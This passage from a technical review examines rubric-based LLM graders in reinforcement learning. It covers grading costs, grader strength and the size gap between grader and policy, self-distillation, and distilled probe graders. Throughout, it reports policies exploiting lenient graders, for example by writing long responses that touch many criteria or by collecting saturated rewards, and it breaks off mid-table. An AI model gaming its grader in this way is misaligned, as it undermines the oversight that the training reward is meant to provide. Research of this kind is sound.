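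GPT-OSS-120B made about one-seventh as many of these errors as GPT-4o-mini, in nearly the same proportions. The proportions also barely changed between medicine and science or from the start of training to the end. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these errors reflect basic difficulties in checking rubrics rather than one model's blind spots. Peng and colleagues' finding that frontier graders also credit partly satisfied criteria supports this conclusion. But GPT-5.4 wrote every description and was one of the three models whose rejection defined the errors, so some of the uniformity may come from how it described them.

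The factor of seven is larger than the gap in the accuracy test, where GPT-4o-mini had about twice as many false positives as GPT-OSS-120B in medicine and three to four times as many in science. The unanimity rule may explain part of the difference, but training should also widen the gap, since each policy drifts towards whatever its own grader accepts.

The stable proportions suggest that the policies probably did not repeat a single trick but learned to write long responses that touch on many of the topics a rubric might contain, which gives a lenient grader more chances to err. Medical responses became 4.1 times as long under GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 times as long under GPT-OSS-120B. Science responses became 2.4 and 1.6 times as long, respectively. Longer responses can also earn credit legitimately by meeting more of the rubric's criteria, so length alone is not evidence of exploitation.

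### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

If a policy peaks at step 200 and then declines, it would help to know when to stop training. The training reward doesn't show the decline, and having three frontier models grade every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which needs no grader.

At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten responses to each test prompt with the rubric included in its instructions. The same policy then calculates how probable each of those responses is, once with the rubric in view and once without it. The gap is

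$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\,\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\,\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If a response averages −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3, which means that a typical token is about 74% as probable without the rubric. The gap moves towards zero as the policy becomes more likely to write, unprompted, what it would have written if it had seen the criteria.

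With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the gap narrowed until the middle of training and then levelled off or widened again. With GPT-OSS-120B, it kept narrowing to the end. Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, but two quantities that both rise early in training will correlate well anyway. The timing of the peaks is better evidence that the gap tracks the panel's reward. In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak, whereas the training grader's reward was highest at or near the last checkpoint.

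The benefit was small. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, which the team repeated with two larger policies, stopping at the signal would have given a panel reward at most 0.13 points below that of the best checkpoint, on a 100-point scale. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward would have given a panel reward between 0.45 and 1.81 points below the best.

The measure depends on the policy being able to follow a rubric when it sees one, which it could do in the medical run with GPT-4o-mini. The responses used for comparison, which the policy wrote with the rubric in view, earned a panel reward between 0.75 and 0.83 at every checkpoint tested. Without the rubric, the policy never got above 0.38.

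However, Moya and colleagues prove that nothing recorded during training, including the policy's own probabilities, can in general reveal whether a grader is accepting errors. Two different standards of correctness can both be consistent with every verdict the grader gave and still differ on which accepted responses are right, and the training run would look the same under both. The gap is subject to this limit because it is calculated from the policy and the text of the rubric. It worked in these runs because the policy, given the rubric, interpreted the criteria much as the panel did. If a policy shared the grader's loose reading, the gap could narrow while the responses got worse. The gap also can't reveal a fault in the rubric, since it measures only how closely the policy follows that rubric.

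### Grader ability or distance from the policy

How much a policy exploits its grader might depend on the grader's absolute capability or on its capability relative to the policy. If it depends on relative capability, a grader that works today will fail once policies catch up with it.

Research on this began before rubric graders were common, when rewards usually came from a reward model, a network trained on choices between pairs of responses to give each response a single score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the reward model's size affects exploitation. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices,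 then used each to supply the reward for a policy of 1.2 billion parameters.

They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same responses. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the true score in reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first term is the improvement from following the reward, and the second is the growing harm from its errors. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the score is $\beta d^*$. The value of $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every size of reward model, so larger models did better because their $\beta$ was smaller. A smaller $\beta$ allows more training before the score starts to fall, and it raises the peak. With $\alpha = 1$, for instance, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4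 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raises the best score from 1.36 to 1.79.

The size of the policy mattered less. The true score of a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model as the smaller policy's, and the gap between predicted and true scores was about the same. Many training methods include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but here it only had the same effect as stopping training earlier.

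Scores in the medical run with GPT-4o-mini also rose and then fell, but there is little reason to expect the same formula to describe them. The formula can be rewritten as $R/R^* = x(1-\log x)$, where $R^*$ is the peak score and $x$ is the distance divided by the distance at the peak. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, distance grew roughly in proportion to training steps when there was no penalty. If the same were true of the medical run, the policy would have lost 57% of its HealthBench gain between steps 200 and 450, three times the measured loss. The medical run used a small penalty, however, so its distance may have grown more slowly.

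Rubric graders also differ from the reward models that Gao and colleagues studied. Those models shared a design and training data, so a larger one matched the same standard more closely. A rubric grader is usually a general language model following written instructions, so its reliability depends on much more than its size. Its errors also occur on particular criteria, which someone can find and rewrite.

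Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the effect of the grader's ability from that of its distance to the policy. The study used 12 pairings of two small policies, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, with graders of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The policies solved school mathematics problems. The grader received the problem and the solution, but no rubric or reference answer, and was asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the grader's probability of answering "Yes".

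Graders accept some wrong answers even before training, so Wang measured the fooled fraction, which is the increase in the share of wrong answers accepted divided by the share rejected before training. If a grader accepts 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later, the fooled fraction is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.5. The table shows the results for the smaller policy. Its second column gives the grader's AUC before training, which is the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

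| Grader | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 0.82 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 0.67 |
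| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 0.37 |

Within each family, the policy fooled the larger grader less. Across families, size predicts the fooled fraction poorly, since it ranges from 0.37 to 0.85 among the three graders with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Graders with a higher AUC tended to be fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between AUC and the fooled fraction over all 12 pairings (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). AUC doesn't fully predict the fooled fraction either, because Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B have almost the same AUC but their fooled fractions differ by 0.14.

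The most direct test of the distance explanation compared two pairings. The 3B Qwen grader was further ahead of the 0.5B policy, in both size and measured skill, than the 7B Qwen grader was of the 1.5B policy. If distance protected a grader, the 3B grader's fooled fraction should have risen no faster than the 7B grader's. It reached 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7B grader. A second comparison of two pairings gave the same result.

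These comparisons favour the grader's own ability as the explanation, but they don't settle the question. Wang defines distance as the grader's skill minus the policy's, and with only two policies, ability and distance give similar predictions for most pairings. The correlation of the fooled fraction with distance was −0.30, and 12 pairings were too few to show that this differs from −0.69. Only one grader was smaller than its policy, and it came from a different model family. The policy fooled it almost completely, but it did the same to a larger grader in the comparison pairing, so the comparison could not show whether the smaller grader was easier to fool. Each pairing had two to four training runs.

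These results may not carry over to rubric rewards, because a grader without a reference answer has to work out the mathematics itself. None of the 12 pairings improved the policy's accuracy on new problems by more than 0.04, while rewarding the 1.5B policy for truly correct answers raised it by 0.054. By contrast, training with GPT-4o-mini on medical rubrics improved the policy substantially before the decline. A rubric lists what to look for, so the grader's ability to solve the problem may matter less. In one comparison from the medical runs that bears on the same question, Mahmoud and colleagues kept GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate started near the same 39% and climbed by about as much.

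## What grading costs and why cheaper graders are chosen

Stronger graders are generally harder to exploit, so the main reason to train with a weaker one is that it is cheaper and faster. The grader has to read every response the policy writes, which costs money. It also slows training, because the trainer can't update the policy until the rewards arrive.

### The bill for one run

Suppose each training step has 64 prompts, the policy writes 16 responses to each, and every rubric has 10 criteria. The grader then gives 64 × 16 × 10 = 10,240 verdicts a step, or about 4.6 million over 450 steps. The cost of a step is

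$$\text{cost} = N\,(t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}})$$

where $N$ is the number of calls to the grader, $t$ the number of tokens per call that it reads (in) or writes (out), and $p$ the price per token.

If every criterion gets its own call, $N$ is 10,240. At 1,500 input tokens per call, the grader processes about 15.4 million tokens per step, mostly because each response is repeated ten times. If one call covers the whole rubric, $N$ falls to 1,024. Each call is longer, perhaps 2,000 tokens, but the total falls to about 2 million.

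Three OpenAI models show the range of prices. For a small model, OpenAI's *API Pricing*, from the time when GPT-5.5 was the flagship, gives $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens for GPT-5.4 mini. For a mid-size one, OpenAI charges $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol on what appears to be its rate card for ChatGPT, so the API price may differ. The frontier price is $10 and $50, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. These are the costs of the whole 450-step run:

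| Grader | Separate calls, input only | Separate calls, 500 output tokens each | One call per response, input only | One call per response, 500 output tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | $5,200 | $15,600 | $700 | $1,700 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $13,800 | $36,900 | $1,800 | $4,100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $69,100 | $184,300 | $9,200 | $20,700 |

A bare verdict of about six tokens would add only 2% to the input cost of a separate call. Explanations cost much more, because an output token costs five or six times as much as an input token. In a call that covers ten criteria, 500 tokens of explanation allows about a sentence on each. Reasoning for 2,000 tokens before every separate verdict would bring the GPT-6 Astra bill to about $530,000.

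For comparison, each medical training run by Mahmoud and colleagues took roughly 576 processor-hours, or about $1,440 at an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour. Even a small grader can therefore cost as much as the rest of the training, and a frontier grader can cost many times more.

The cost of grading depends almost as much on how the team arranges the calls as on which model it uses. Counting input only, grading all the criteria for a response in one call to GPT-6 Astra costs less than twice as much as making a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini for each criterion. But grading several criteria in one call can reduce accuracy, as Peng and colleagues found on coding trajectories.

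Caching makes it cheaper to use a separate call for each criterion. If ten calls begin with the same prompt and response, the provider can store that shared text and charge less for reading it again. For GPT-6 Astra, storing costs $12.50 per million tokens and each later reading costs $1. With about 1,440 shared tokens and 56 for the criterion, caching cuts the input bill for separate calls from $69,100 to about $16,900, which is still nearly twice the bill for a single call per response. Anthropic charges a twentieth of its normal input price for cached tokens on Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI also halves its prices for batch jobs, but these are slow, so they suit a final evaluation better than training.

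Token counts from real training runs are similar. In the medical runs of *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, each step had 256 responses with about 30 criteria each, and GPT-5.5, with reasoning turned off, graded every criterion in a separate call. That came to 7,716 calls and about 11.1 million input tokens a step. At the list price of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, a step would cost about $57, and 150 steps about $8,500.

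In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a 4B Qwen3 policy to follow instructions, with Gemini-3-Flash as the grader. Grading cost about $12 for 50 steps. Each step had 32 prompts, 8 responses per prompt and an average of 7.4 criteria, so the run needed about 95,000 verdicts at roughly 13 cents per thousand. At that rate, the 4.6 million verdicts in the example would cost about $580. This is far below the table's figure for separate calls to a small model, probably in part because of prompt caching.

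### Grading time

A cheaper grader may also be faster, but whether that shortens the run depends on how many calls the trainer makes at once. If $N$ calls take $t$ seconds each and $C$ of them run in parallel, grading takes about $Nt/C$ seconds.

In the medical runs with GPT-5.5, a typical step took 2,274 seconds, including 460 to generate the responses and 1,451 to grade them. The trainer made eight calls at a time, so each call must have taken about 1.5 seconds. A grader twice as fast would have cut the step by about 725 seconds, or 32%. With 64 calls at a time, grading would have taken about 180 seconds and the whole step about 1,000. A grader twice as fast would then have saved 90 seconds, or 9%.

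The saving can shrink further if grading overlaps with generation. In Thinking Machines' *Rubric-based Grading for LLMs*, a training recipe, the same routine generates and grades each response, so short responses can get their rewards while the policy is still writing the long ones. If grading keeps up with generation, a faster grader only shortens the wait for the last few responses to be graded.

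Providers restrict parallel calls with rate limits, which cap the requests or tokens an account may use per minute. With a limit of 2 million tokens a minute, grading the example takes about one minute a step with one call per response, but nearly eight with separate calls. The limits can also be erratic. In one measured medical step with GPT-5.5, they blocked 739 attempts, and the trainer had to send those requests to another endpoint. In a science step, they blocked only 12.

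Calls can also fail. If one in a thousand failed, a step with 10,240 calls would have about ten failures. The trainer can wait and retry, which delays the whole step, or drop the response. If it counts a failed call as an unmet criterion, it records a false negative and penalises the response for the outage. The GPT-5.5 runs allowed 50 seconds per call and three retries. In the two measured steps, all 11,712 requests eventually returned a usable verdict.

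### How researchers choose

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) give the most explicit example of choosing a grader by cost, in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*. They collected human verdicts on two to six responses to each of 1,000 prompts, half from general users and half written by experts in science and mathematics. They plotted each candidate grader's AUC against its cost per response. The candidates' average AUC was 0.811 on the general prompts and 0.768 on the expert ones. Because the graders answered only "present" or "not present", AUC equals balanced accuracy here, so the average balanced error rate on the expert prompts was about 23%.

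Some candidates were on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other candidate was both cheaper and more accurate. The frontier was the same for both kinds of prompt, and the team picked GPT-4.1-mini from it to balance accuracy and cost. Graders off the frontier can change rank without altering it, so the matching frontiers are not enough to support the team's conclusion that the subject doesn't affect how graders compare with one another. In the test by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano lost much more accuracy in science than the stronger graders did.

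The plot also measures the accuracy of verdicts on fixed responses, so it can't show how much policy quality the extra money would buy.

Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both grade three research systems on 65 questions. Gemini-3-Flash was five to six times cheaper and ranked the systems in the same order. But the two graders agreed on only 78.5% of verdicts, and Gemini-3-Flash gave one system a score of 0.771, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it 0.620. The cheaper grader may be good enough to rank three systems, but training requires it to rank similar responses to the same prompt, which is harder.

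Cost can also decide which experiments a team runs. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, left out their usual comparison runs for two model families because of the grading cost. Another measurement needed about 32,000 gradings per subject, so they replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4-mini, although the smaller model was more lenient. A training run can need about 30 times as many gradings.

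These are the main training graders in eight papers from 2025 and 2026:

| Paper | Year | Training grader | Evidence on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | 2025 | GPT-4o-mini | Trained the best policy of four graders |
| Rezaei and colleagues | 2025 | GPT-4.1-mini | Balanced AUC and cost |
| Feng and colleagues | 2025 | o4-mini | Trained the best policy of four graders |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2026 | Qwen3-32B | A 235B grader added almost nothing |
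| Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | Qwen3-235B | A 32B grader did essentially as well |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | 2026 | Gemini-3-Flash | Cheaper, with the same ranking of three systems |
| Rezaei and colleagues | 2026 | GPT-4o-mini | A stronger grader trained a better policy in science |
| *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* | 2026 | GPT-5.5, reasoning off | Repeated verdicts rarely differed |

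Five of the eight used a small commercial model. One used a flagship commercial model with reasoning turned off, which kept the output to about six tokens per verdict. The other two used open models, which a team can run on its own processors. The team then pays for hardware instead of tokens and avoids rate limits.

### Sending only some verdicts to a stronger grader

A team could have a small grader judge everything and send only its uncertain verdicts to a stronger one. At the input prices above, using GPT-5.4 mini for every verdict and GPT-6 Astra for a tenth of them would cost 0.75 + 0.1 × 10 = $1.75 per million tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-6 Astra alone. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest a similar scheme that uses several graders only for low-confidence cases, but they didn't test it.

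It is easy to calculate how much money escalation saves, but hard to calculate how accurate it is. Escalation helps only if the small grader is uncertain when it is wrong, and a policy can learn to produce responses that the grader confidently misjudges. The second judgment also has to be more accurate than the first. On a set of chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini-3-Flash alone matched the reference label 60.4% of the time. Adding two weaker models, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama-3.1-8B, and taking a majority vote lowered this to 57.1% and cost more.

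Another rule would be to have a stronger grader recheck every criterion that the small grader marks as met, since the policy learns to exploit undeserved credit. The medical accuracy test by Mahmoud and colleagues gives a rough idea of the effect. Assuming 30% of criteria were truly met, GPT-4o-mini credited about a third of all criteria. Having GPT-OSS-120B recheck those would cut false positives from 10.3% of verdicts to at most 4.8%. False negatives could rise from 6.8% to as much as 10%, because the stronger grader would sometimes withdraw credit that the response had earned. This scheme's accuracy during training would still need testing.

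### Grading only the most informative criteria

Many verdicts contribute nothing to the update because every response in the group gets the same verdict on that criterion. This was true of between 52% and 81% of criteria in the training data of *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. The paper's method, Rubric Response Theory, tries to predict which criteria will distinguish between the responses and grades the responses only on those.

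The method borrows a model from educational testing. Each response has an unknown quality $z$, and each criterion has a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$, which is how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. The probability that a response meets the criterion is $P = \Phi(u)$, where $u = a(z-b)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts $a$ and $b$ from the text of the prompt and criterion. The expected information from a verdict is

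$$I(z) = a^2\,\frac{\phi(u)^2}{P(1-P)}$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density. With $a = 1$, a criterion that a response has an even chance of meeting gives 0.64 units of information. One that it has a 98% chance of meeting gives only 0.12. Doubling the discrimination of the first criterion would quadruple its information.

For each prompt, the trainer picks the criterion that gives the most total information across the group of responses and has the grader judge every response on it. It then updates its estimate of each response's quality and picks the next criterion, until the budget runs out. The trainer uses the estimated quality as the reward instead of the weighted sum.

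These are the average scores on four datasets after training Qwen3.5-4B, as percentages of the available rubric points:

| Training | Share of criteria graded | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.0 |
| Weighted sum | 100% | 73.8 |
| Weighted sum, random criteria | 50% | 71.4 |
| Rubric Response Theory | 100% | 75.2 |
| Rubric Response Theory, selected criteria | 80% | 74.9 |
| Rubric Response Theory, selected criteria | 50% | 73.9 |

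When the grader judges half the criteria, the method matches the weighted sum with all of them, using 49% fewer grader calls in medicine and science. But this comparison changes both the reward and the number of criteria judged, and the new reward is better than the weighted sum even when the grader judges every criterion. Compared with the same method using all the criteria, judging half of them lowers the score by 1.3 points, and judging 80% lowers it by 0.3. Each condition was trained only once, so the 0.3-point difference could easily be chance.

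At half the grading budget, the median step was 23.5% shorter than under full grading in medicine and 28.7% shorter in science. But in science, the slowest tenth of steps each took at least 7,844 seconds, compared with 3,169 under full grading, so the median overstates the saving in total time.

Grading only some of the criteria saves money mainly when each criterion has its own call. In the example at the start of this section, dropping five of the ten criteria from a single call would remove about 280 of its 2,000 tokens, or 14%. Grading the other five in separate calls would still use 7.7 million tokens a step, nearly four times as many as grading each response in one call with the full rubric.

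Skipping criteria that every response is likely to meet is also risky. If the policy stops meeting one of them, such as including a safety warning, the reward won't fall until the trainer selects that criterion again. The selection experiments kept the predicting network fixed during training, so its predictions couldn't adapt to such a change.

### Training without a grader

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* removes the grader from training. It relies on models writing much better responses when they can see the rubric. Adding the rubric to the prompt raised the share of rubric points that four tested models earned by 43 to 46 percentage points in medicine and 31 to 35 in science.

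The method uses two copies of the same model. The student receives only the prompt and writes one response. The teacher, which stays frozen, receives the prompt, the rubric and the student's response up to each token, and gives probabilities for the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every position. In the bicarbonate example, a student about to recommend a dose might give a higher probability to 780 mEq, while a teacher with the rubric gives a higher probability to 150 mEq. Training therefore corrects the student at the point where the two differ, which a single reward for the whole response can't do.

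Rezaei and colleagues compared self-distillation with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and GPT-5.4 as the evaluator. GRPO needed about 1.0 million grader calls in medicine and 1.6 million in science. At 2,000 input and 500 output tokens a call, the medical calls would cost about $3,750 with GPT-5.4 mini and $45,000 with GPT-6 Astra. Self-distillation needed no grader calls and only one response per prompt in each pass instead of 16, but it also has to run the teacher.

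The average improvements were nearly the same, at 6.1 points for self-distillation and 5.9 for GRPO in medicine, and 4.9 and 4.5 in science. But the results differed by model family. GRPO scored higher in seven of eight comparisons with the two Qwen2.5 models, while self-distillation scored higher in seven of eight with the two Qwen3 models, which reason before answering. Most of the margins are small and nearly all come from single training runs, but a team should probably not assume the two methods are interchangeable for its own model.

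A stronger grader also changed the result. For Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO with GPT-OSS-120B scored 36.7 in medicine, level with self-distillation at 36.8. In science, GRPO scored 39.2 and self-distillation 35.9. Removing the grader therefore didn't lower scores relative to GRPO with GPT-4o-mini, but it lowered the science score by over three points relative to GRPO with GPT-OSS-120B.

Self-distillation may lead to fewer false medical claims than GRPO, an advantage that rubric scores don't capture. GPT-5.4 checked the medical claims in the Qwen2.5-7B policies' responses and judged 31% of them false before training. At the last checkpoint it audited, the share was 45% after GRPO with GPT-4o-mini and 35% after self-distillation. GPT-5.4 had no sources to consult, so the difference between the methods is more informative than the percentages themselves.

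The method can teach a model only what it already does when it sees the rubric, and the student acquired only about 20% of the teacher's advantage in medicine and 11% in science. These shares are rough, because the team measured the advantage with a more lenient grader and on different prompts. The advantage costs little to measure before training, and if a model barely improves when it sees the rubric, paying for a grader is probably the better choice.

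## Small graders trained to imitate large ones

Self-distillation saves money by removing the grader. A less drastic option is to collect a few thousand verdicts from a large, expensive grader, train a small model to reproduce them, and use the small model to grade the whole training run. The large grader is called the teacher, and the small model is called a distilled grader.

Xie and colleagues list *Prometheus* (2024), an open model trained to evaluate text against a rubric, among the predecessors of their work. More recent experiments use distilled graders to train policies, which is a harder test of a grader than checking whether it agrees with its teacher model.

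### From the teacher's verdicts to a small grader

Distillation starts with the teacher grading a set of responses. In the science dataset of Xie and colleagues, GPT-4o received each of 3,000 responses with its full rubric and wrote a short justification and a Yes or No for every criterion, at a total cost of $14.53.

The team set aside whole questions for testing. The two responses to a question share a rubric, so if one were in the training set and the other in the test set, a grader could do well by remembering which criteria are usually met. A tougher test also uses responses from models that contributed none to the training set. This is closer to reinforcement learning, where the policy's responses keep changing.

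The most direct way to train the small model on these labels is to fine-tune it to write the teacher's verdicts. For the 1.7B Qwen3 model, this raised the accuracy of written verdicts on PointRubric from 0.518 to 0.902, and macro-F1 in science from 0.443 to 0.708. But it lowered the 8B model's accuracy on PointRubric from 0.888 to 0.846. The models were trained to give verdicts on a whole rubric but tested on one criterion at a time, and this mismatch may have hurt the 8B model because it already handled the test format well.

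The small model can also learn to write the teacher's reasoning before the verdict. It then gets much more information from each training example, but it has to write out reasoning for every response it grades.

A third method is reinforcement learning on agreement. The small model writes its own reasoning and earns a reward for reaching the teacher's decision. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used this method for graders that give a whole response a score from 0 to 9. If the teacher's score is $s$ and the small model's is $\hat s$, the reward is

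$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81}$$

and an invalid score earns −1. A score of 5 where the teacher gave 7 earns 0.95, while a score of 0 where the teacher gave 9 earns nothing.

A probe leaves the small model unchanged. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Xie and colleagues gave the model the question, the response and one criterion, and asked whether the response satisfied it. They took the activations $h$ at the last token of this prompt, from a single layer, and trained a linear classifier on them:

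$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, so that $p$ is high when GPT-4o marked the criterion as met and low when it didn't. The probe never writes a verdict, so it can't make formatting errors. When the probe supplies a training reward, $p$ replaces the usual 1 or 0.

### What a probe finds in a small model

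Probes agreed with GPT-4o far more often than written verdicts did. These are the macro-F1 scores on the science test questions:

| Model | Written verdicts after fine-tuning | Probe, model unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.607 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.708 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.673 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.642 | 0.864 |

Even the probe on the 0.6B model beat the written verdicts of the 8B model, with or without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model before fitting the probe made almost no difference. In the 1.7B model, the probe's accuracy rose until about layer 16 of 28 and then stayed level.

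The probe also corrected the 1.7B model's extreme leniency. False positives fell from about a third of verdicts to 6.7%, so the probe caught about four in five unmet criteria, but false negatives more than doubled, to 9.0%. In one case, the probe rejected a response that gave a wavefunction decaying exponentially on both sides of a point, as the criterion required.

Few labels are necessary. A probe trained on 100 questions reached 0.805, and ten times as many questions raised this only to 0.834.

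The probe is less accurate on responses from models outside its training set, which contained only the dataset's reference answers and responses from Qwen3-4B. When Xie and colleagues added responses from Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B to the test questions, the 1.7B probe's macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741.

The probe's accuracy fell further on unfamiliar responses than that average suggests, because half of the enlarged test set still came from the original sources. Its accuracy was 84.3% on the original responses and 74.6% on the enlarged set. Both halves have the same questions and criteria, so its accuracy on the new responses must have been about 2 × 74.6 − 84.3 = 64.9%.

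The probe may have learned partly to recognise the source of a response. If reference answers usually meet more criteria than Qwen3-4B's answers, or fewer, knowing the source helps to predict the verdict. This wouldn't help with responses from a new model, or in GRPO, where all the responses in a group come from the same policy. The probe put 88.8% of response pairs in the same order as GPT-4o, but each pair had one response from each source, so this doesn't show how well it would order responses from a single policy.

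Changing the subject between training and testing lowered scores less. A probe trained on science scored 0.718 on medical rubrics, compared with 0.782 for one trained on medicine. The two tests used different data, so the comparison is rough.

### Policies trained with probes

For the training runs, Xie and colleagues fitted a new 1.7B probe on only 500 responses, with labels that cost about $2.43. They don't report this probe's accuracy. The 0.835 score is from a different probe, whose labels cost about $11.62.

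The policy was Qwen3-4B-Base, trained with GRPO on science questions with four responses to each. The team compared the runs at step 800, by which point the grader had scored 25,600 responses. Grading them all with GPT-4o would have cost about $124 at the same price as the probe's labels.

GPT-4o then scored each policy on 100 reserved questions. The intervals come from resampling those questions.

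| Training grader | Policy's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

Every grader improved the policy greatly, and the 1.7B probe produced the highest score. Its lead over the 8B grader with written verdicts is less certain, because the intervals overlap and each grader trained only one policy. The 8B grader also had no fine-tuning and had to give verdicts without explaining them, so it wasn't the best possible 8B grader. The experiment is stronger evidence that a small probe can match such a grader than that it can beat one. No policy was trained with GPT-4o as the grader, so the table doesn't show how much policy quality was lost by imitating it.

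Up to step 800, grading took 2.33 hours of total computing time with the probe and 24.98 hours with the 8B grader, 10.7 times as much. The 8B model has 4.7 times as many parameters, and the rest of the difference probably arises because it has to write out its verdicts. The whole run took 8 hours 52 minutes with the probe and 11 hours 12 minutes with the 8B grader, only 1.26 times as long. This gap was smaller because many grading calls ran at the same time, and both runs also spent time generating responses and updating the policy.

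The 4B and 8B probes were more accurate than the 1.7B probe on fixed responses but trained worse policies. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes saturated the reward. They checked eight groups of responses from step 800 for three of the graders. The last column repeats GPT-4o's score for each policy.

| Training grader | Average reward | Typical spread within a group | GPT-4o's score |
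|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.911 | 0.032 | 0.643 |
| 8B probe | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 0.506 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.706 | 0.102 | 0.594 |

The 8B probe gave almost every response full marks, but GPT-4o gave the policy trained with it only about half of the available points. One response was full of repeated markers that open an assistant's turn, and GPT-4o gave it zero.

GRPO scales up even tiny differences in reward, so training can continue with a spread of 0.0005. The policy may therefore have been training on noise.

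The 1.7B probe also graded leniently. Its average reward was 0.27 above GPT-4o's score, compared with a gap of 0.11 for the 8B grader with written verdicts. The comparison is rough because the rewards come from 32 training responses and GPT-4o's scores come from other questions. But it suggests that by step 800 the probe, which trained the best policy, was giving a lot of undeserved credit. It may have trained a good policy anyway because it still separated some good responses from bad ones.

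### Checking a result that one model both taught and scored

GPT-4o supplied both the probe's labels and the final scores, so a policy that exploits GPT-4o's mistakes could score higher than it should. Xie and colleagues made three further checks.

A team member compared answers from the untrained policy and the policy trained with the 1.7B probe on 100 questions, without knowing which was which. The annotator preferred the trained policy on 72 questions and the untrained one on 6, with 13 ties and 9 uncertain cases. GPT-4o preferred the trained policy on 80. This is good evidence that training improved the answers. But the annotator saw no answers from the policy trained with the 8B grader, so the comparison can't confirm which grader was better.

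GPT-5 also regraded a set of fixed responses and agreed with GPT-4o on 85.3% of criteria. Those responses didn't come from the trained policies, so this check can't show whether the policies had learned to exploit GPT-4o. The 1.7B probe agreed with GPT-4o about as often as GPT-5, another frontier model, did: 84.3% of the time, though on a different sample.

The third check hardly depends on GPT-4o. The trained policy's accuracy rose from 33.5% to 38.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers. The gain of about ten questions out of 198 is modest, but it doesn't come from writing answers that a grader model favors.

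### Distilled graders that reason

A probe grades without generating text. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested whether a distilled grader trains better policies if it reasons before grading. They distilled GPT-OSS-120B into Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, using about 164,000 training examples.

The teacher also scored the finished policies, as in the design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton used for reward models. If a policy scores well with the distilled grader and badly with the teacher, it must have exploited a difference between the two. The design can't detect mistakes that both graders make.

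Each distilled grader gave an overall score from 0 to 9 instead of separate verdicts. The table shows each grader's agreement with the teacher on fixed responses, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The last column shows how the teacher's scores for the policies changed during training.

| Distilled grader | Agreement | Teacher's scores for the policies |
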